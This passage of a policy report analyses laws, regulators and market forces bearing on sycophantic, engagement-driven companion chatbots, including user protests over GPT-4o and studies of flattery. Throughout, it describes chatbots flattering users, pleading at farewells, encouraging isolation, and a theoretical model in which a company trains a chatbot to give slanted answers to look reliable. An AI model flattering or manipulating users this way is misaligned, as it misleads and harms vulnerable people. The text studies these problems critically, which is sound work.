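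The full audit reports are not public, although companies must publish summaries. Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, and that exemption will probably cover many companion apps. The auditor must check how the company tested its safeguards but does not have to examine its reward signals.

These penalties could strengthen deterrence because a state has to prove only that the company broke the rules, while a family suing under the same law has to prove actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. If a California operator negligently exposed 10,000 children to a banned practice, it could owe up to $50 million, or up to $150 million if it acted intentionally.

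Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. The new law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, apparently from January. For six months, California may therefore have no rule in either statute that requires break reminders for children or limits sexual content in chats with them.

### Other states and the companies' influence

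Most of the other state laws require some mix of disclosure, crisis protocols and protection for minors. Tobey and colleagues single out Connecticut, which forbids a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is stricter than a duty to take reasonable measures. Any chatbot built on a language model is capable of a harmful reply, so companies may find it safer to exclude minors than to rely on safeguards.

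Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws take effect in July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tennessee's narrower law bans AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals.

Companies have influenced the wording of these laws. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. In New York, business groups fought an earlier draft that let families sue for punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned of "unquantifiable litigation risk". The June text instead left enforcement to the attorney general. Lobbying is a plausible reason for the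 change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Congress and the threat to state laws

Two federal bills would change developers' incentives. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective design and would protect adults as well as minors. It would also classify AI systems as products, which would settle the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

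The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). The House passed its own package of child safety bills on 29 June, but disagreements with the Senate left the package's future unclear, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. A Senate committee then approved four rival proposals covering addictive features and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. At the end of October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

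Congress could also weaken existing rules by passing a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws on the same subject. A bipartisan House proposal from June would do this for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, but it would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

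State chatbot laws for children may survive even if Congress passes a bill pre-empting state AI laws. MultiState reports that the Trump administration asked Congress not to pre-empt state laws on child safety, although the president has warned states against regulating AI in general. An exception for child safety might not save rules that also protect adults, such as crisis protocols for all users.

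### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release.

The answers to these questions bear directly on the motive claim because they could show whether companies rewarded longer use in training or chose releases because they increased use. No state chatbot law requires companies to reveal this. But the commission opened the inquiry as a study, so the orders don't require companies to change anything. A similar study of social media began in December 2020 and produced a staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, long after the models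 it described were out of date. The commission could act sooner by suing a company for unfair or deceptive practices.

### Europe and China

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

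A chatbot that talks a lonely user out of seeing friends could fall under the ban, but a regulator would have to show that it caused significant harm or was likely to. Ordinary flattery would rarely meet that test. The law covers techniques that either aim to distort behavior or have that effect, so a regulator without internal records could rely on the effect. A company whose model learned to flatter by accident could still argue that the technique was not deliberately manipulative.

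China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours and have a person take over when someone expresses suicidal intent. It would also forbid providers from designing services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social contact. The US state laws mostly do not regulate developers' goals in this way, but the ban would not cover unintended flattery. The duty to monitor users' emotions would also mean closer surveillance of intimate conversations.

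### Vague rules and free speech

Developers can't reliably comply with a rule if they don't know what it prohibits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Washington's law doesn't define "excessive praise", and that a ban on promoting isolation is hard to apply when a child's family is abusive. Gluck told ABC News that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing examples, a standard set of test conversations and an acceptable failure rate, so that companies could check a model before releasing it.

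The constitutional objection is more serious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243 partly because of its proposed ban on unpredictable rewards. It argued that the ban would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, the group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting all users, especially adults. The final law left out the ban.

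Litigation over California's 2024 law on personalised social media feeds suggests that limits on notifications and hours are more likely to survive in court than bans on flattery. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for the time being but blocked a rule about showing minors the number of likes on a post, because that rule regulated content. The litigation continued into 2026. California and Washington, but not Oregon, wrote their chatbot laws so that the rest would survive if a court struck down one part.

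Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to another federal bill on related grounds, arguing that families should decide these matters for themselves. California's parental controls partly address this objection by letting parents change the defaults. The controls do less for teenagers whose parents are absent or who need to discuss something they can't tell their parents.

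### Age checks and unprotected adults

The strictest rules depend on a reliable way to tell children from adults. In California, a phone's operating system or app store will send developers a user's age bracket, so a chatbot maker may never see an identity document. People using a browser may have to have their face scanned, show government identification or use a cryptographic check that reveals only whether they are a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed regulations do not accept a user's own statement of age as proof.

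Even a fairly accurate age check would inconvenience many adults. If a facial scan mistook 2% of 100 million adults for children, two million people would have to prove their age or accept the children's version. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification one of several ineffective ideas that legislators have copied from social media laws. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards. But parental controls also depend on knowing which users are children, and few parents turn them on unprompted.

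Age rules can also encourage companies to exclude minors instead of improving their chatbots. Under Adam's Law, an operator that keeps children out has to check ages and explain how it does so, but avoids the rules on flattery, memory and audits. If other companies follow Character.AI in barring minors from open-ended chat, fewer children will use flattering chatbots, but the design of those chatbots will not change.

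Adults get much less protection. The limits on engagement techniques in Washington, Oregon and California would not have applied to Michael Lines or the other adults in the lawsuits. California lets an operator skip age checks if it gives everyone the children's protections, but the two-hour limit would then apply to adults too, and few companies are likely to accept that. New York may protect some adults indirectly. Under its June text, a company can offer the banned features only to people it has confirmed are not minors, so adults who decline the check should get a less flattering chatbot.

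### Evidence of effects

SB 243 has been in force for eleven months, but no published study has measured whether it changed what chatbots write or how users fare. Companies do not have to send California their first reports until July 2027. Those reports will count referrals to crisis services, which can rise either because detection of distress improved or because more users are in distress.

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors soon after Newsom signed SB 243, but the bill didn't require the ban, and the company faced other pressures.

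The Washington and Oregon laws offer a better test because their limits on engagement begin on a known date. Researchers could repeat the farewell audit in December 2026 and again in early 2027, using simulated 15-year-olds with accounts in those states and in states without such laws. If manipulative replies fell from 37% to 27%, about 340 replies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The sample would need to be larger if replies from the same app were similar to each other. If replies improved everywhere at once, companies might have changed their chatbots nationwide to comply with the strictest states, but researchers could not rule out other causes. They would also need to count curiosity hooks separately, in case companies replaced pleading with tactics the laws allow.

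## Users, rivals, buyers and insurers

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025 within days of users complaining, though no court or statute forced it to. Users can't always be relied on to complain, because people tend to rate flattering replies highly and often don't recognise them as flattery. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, gives an example from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. A user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied, in the measured tone of a counsellor, that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

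People who don't notice a chatbot's flattery, or can't connect it with harm that appears months later, have no reason to look for one that flatters them less.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots and each earns $100 million a year. Each must decide whether its chatbot will flatter users. Flattery costs a company $10 million a year in lawsuits and bad publicity. If only one company's chatbot flatters, that company also takes $20 million of revenue from its rival. The table shows what a company earns in each case. All the figures are invented.

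| | Rival is restrained | Rival flatters |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is restrained** | $100m | $80m |
| **Company flatters** | $110m | $90m |

As with the two apps deciding whether to limit teenagers' use, neither company will give up flattery on its own. Each company earns $10 million more by flattering users, whatever its rival does, so both flatter and earn $90 million each.

In general, flattery is profitable when it costs less than the revenue at stake between the companies. A fine of more than $10 million a year would reverse the result. So would a rule that bound both companies, which is the purpose of the clause on rivals in Meta's settlement. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) also calls for large and small chatbot companies to share safety standards for teenagers. Harm to users appears in the table only if someone makes the company pay for it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) points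 out that the public usually bears such costs unless a court finds the company liable.

The crucial number is how much business a company would lose by designing its chatbot less for engagement. If few people would leave for a more flattering rival, restraint could be profitable even without a law requiring it.

### What users did when ChatGPT changed

In April 2025, users mocked GPT-4o for praising everything. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from the consumer app with no notice period. Many users, perhaps including some of the same people, demanded it back. On 8 August, Sam Altman promised to restore it for Plus subscribers and said the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, all paying users could select it again.

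OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers wanted it, even though the company had recently acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This is good evidence that demand can work against safety.

The protest was about more than warmth. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and some did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model, and posts that described the change as coercive were more likely to demand rights for users. The sudden removal of any familiar product might therefore have caused some of the same anger.

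One user wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." Switching to a rival is the threat that matters in the two-company game, but posting about it doesn't show that the user cancelled a subscription. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users.

Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer by adding phrases such as "good question" and "great start", and said internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. In November, OpenAI described GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default". Users could also choose a style, such as Friendly, Professional or Cynical.

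In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's head of applications, Simo, argued that a single default could not suit everyone. Letting users choose could weaken the dilemma in the game, because a company could keep its default restrained and let people who want warmth select it instead of losing them to a rival. OpenAI offered the choice but also made the default warmer.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from people who preferred the model had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage applied to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number would be 800,000.

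The 0.1% figure understates the preference for GPT-4o because only paying users could select it, and they had to pick it from a menu. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that from September 2025, OpenAI could move a sensitive conversation to another model, whichever one the user had selected.

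The protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, though a few committed people may have written many of them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its removal. If so, the users with the most at stake in a safer design may campaign hardest against it.

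Users' reactions in April and August are compatible, because people dislike obviously absurd praise and some of them also value a chatbot that seems to understand them. The retirement shows that OpenAI was willing to disappoint this group once it was small and a warmer replacement was available. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people cancelled or moved to a rival, and the table can't be filled in without those numbers.

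### Whether more flattery attracts more users

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In March 2026, 1,510 American adults made decisions about things such as savings, taxes and sharing money. Before some decisions, they talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% of the more flattering chatbot's.

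People rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but a company hoping to win users with more flattery would need people to prefer the more flattering chatbot.

Extra flattery may have made the advice less informative. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. It also brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, but this convergence almost disappeared with the more flattering chatbot.

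Demand for flattery probably depends on what people use a chatbot for, so companion apps would face more of it than coding tools. Someone who wants the right figure for a tax bill may still want support when describing a quarrel. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which most people discussing personal problems chose the flattering chatbot.

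Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested what happens when a chatbot flatters less than usual. They gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions and had 398 people either debate public policy with it or get its comments on their emails. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on factual questions when a simulated user kept disputing its answers, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The two versions told to flatter got no better ratings than the ordinary one. Each version had only about 50 users in each study, so the researchers could have missed small differences.

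Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary chatbots already flatter about as much as most people want. If so, a company would gain little by adding flattery and could lose customers by removing it, so competition would keep flattery roughly where it is.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the arguments on each side. Every model gave more arguments for the side the user leaned towards. Since 2024, this average tilt has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not statistically significant. The estimate's uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 1.8 points a year to a rise of about 1.3. By this measure, competition has neither made chatbots steadily more flattering nor rewarded companies for making them less so.

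The comparison counts every model equally, however many people use it. The messages were also about economic decisions, and most of the replies came from models without the apps around them. A companion app could have become much more flattering over the same period without affecting the result.

### Flattery as a way to look reliable

Competition could produce flattery even if nobody enjoyed being flattered. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that advertises what its chatbot does best and wants users to think the chatbot is equally reliable on their own topic.

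Suppose a user believes that a diet takes off 2 kg, and the chatbot finds evidence that points to 6 kg. An honest chatbot gives a weighted average of the two:

answer = 2 + β × (6 − 2)

Here β is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the chatbot's evidence is more reliable. If the chatbot were as reliable as advertised, with β = 0.75, it would answer 5 kg. On this topic β is only 0.5, so its honest answer is 4 kg. A timid answer therefore suggests weak evidence, and the company gains by training the chatbot to exaggerate. With these numbers, the answer that best protects its reputation is about 4.4 kg if users never check and 4.2 kg if they check every answer.

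The incentive can reverse if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Checks tend to expose a less reliable chatbot, so the company benefits when answers stay close to what users already believe. The chatbot may then give an answer of less than 4 kg, which is sycophancy. When the advertised reliability is high enough, the company's best policy is sycophantic wherever surprise leads to more checking, so even a company that competes on accuracy may have a reason to flatter users.

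This theoretical model covers a single company whose users know how it trained the chatbot. Cheng and Reshidi don't show that any developer reasons this way. But their model suggests that users could remove this particular reward for flattery by checking welcome answers as often as surprising ones.

### Selling restraint

OpenAI itself has promoted restraint. Shortly before launching GPT-5, it said ChatGPT shouldn't tell people whether to break up with a boyfriend but should help them weigh the decision. GPT-5 scored much lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o, so the company changed the design as well as the message. The user protests and warmer updates that followed gave rivals a reason to be cautious about making similar changes.

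A company can also promise not to carry advertising, but it would still profit from keeping subscribers. A promise to keep a sycophancy score below a stated level would affect the design more directly.

Customers could reward restraint more easily if they could compare products. Rozado's *The Age of AI Flattery* compared how much models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and others flattered users in 2,400 simulated conversations. Such rankings depend on what the tester counts as flattery. Cheng and Reshidi cite a survey in which experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualified, so a company can advertise whichever ranking suits it. The flat trend across 102 models also gives no sign that published comparisons have made the average chatbot less flattering.

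App stores can put more pressure on developers than a ranking can. If a store raised a companion app's age rating, the app could lose young users at once. But like a legal age limit, a higher rating could leave the chatbot unchanged for adults.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors could help measure how much business a company loses through restraint. Researchers could compare its usage and revenue before and after November 2025 with those of rival apps that continued to admit teenagers. If the rivals grew as Character.AI shrank, the ban probably sent users to them. If Character.AI and its rivals both stayed level, it lost less business through restraint than the two-company game assumes.

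### Business customers

A business has a clearer reason than a private user to want accuracy, because it often pays for the chatbot's mistakes. This can change the result of the game. Suppose half of each chatbot company's $100 million in revenue comes from businesses. If only one company flatters users, it takes 20% of its rival's consumer revenue, or $10 million, but loses 10% of its own business revenue, or $5 million. The net gain of $5 million is less than the $10 million cost of flattery, so restraint is more profitable.

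That works only if both groups get the same chatbot. A company can sell a warm version to consumers and a plainer one to businesses, which leaves consumers with as much flattery as before. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, a developer asked in a forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, whether the change applied only to the ChatGPT app. The developer was about to release a product built on GPT-5 and complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in its replies. This is one person's report, but it suggests that keeping the two versions separate may be difficult.

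OpenAI has given organisations more control over when their models change. Customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans could try GPT-5.1 for seven days before it became their default, and during that time it stayed off unless they turned it on. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says they can also keep some older models for a limited period. These terms help a business that has built its work around one model, but they do not make the next model less flattering.

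### Investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic also disclosed a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, promises to compensate customers without limit, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for.

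A company can meet its duty to disclose a risk without reducing it. Disclosure affects design only if investors pay less for the shares of a riskier company, or if managers expect them to. Anthropic's warning also concerns disasters far larger than one person's delusion. OpenAI's filing, which is still confidential, could reveal more about flattery, because the company would have to tell investors about any lawsuits it considers a serious financial risk.

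### Insurers

Insurers could reward safer design with lower premiums. Suppose a redesign would cut a chatbot maker's expected claims from $30 million to $20 million a year. An insurer that recognised the improvement could lower the annual premium by about $10 million. An insurer that charged every chatbot maker the same premium would give the company no reason to redesign.

Many insurers are instead refusing to cover the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude it. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading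 through general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people, and through policies for professional mistakes. These articles are mainly about businesses that use AI, and none reports that an exclusion led a chatbot maker to change its product.

An exclusion can still give a company an incentive to redesign. A company without cover keeps the whole $10 million saving from the redesign, because it would otherwise have paid those claims itself. This incentive works if the company is large enough to pay the claims. Suppose the maker of a small companion app has $5 million in assets and a 2% chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit. The expected damages are $1 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000. Without insurance, the injured family would also receive at most $5 million of the $50 million.

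Some insurers may try to prevent losses as well as pay for them. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million to monitor the AI agents that its customers run, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A bad action may be easy to identify when software carries out tasks. An insurer of companion chatbots would have to know how much a lower sycophancy score reduces the number of people harmed, and nobody has measured that.
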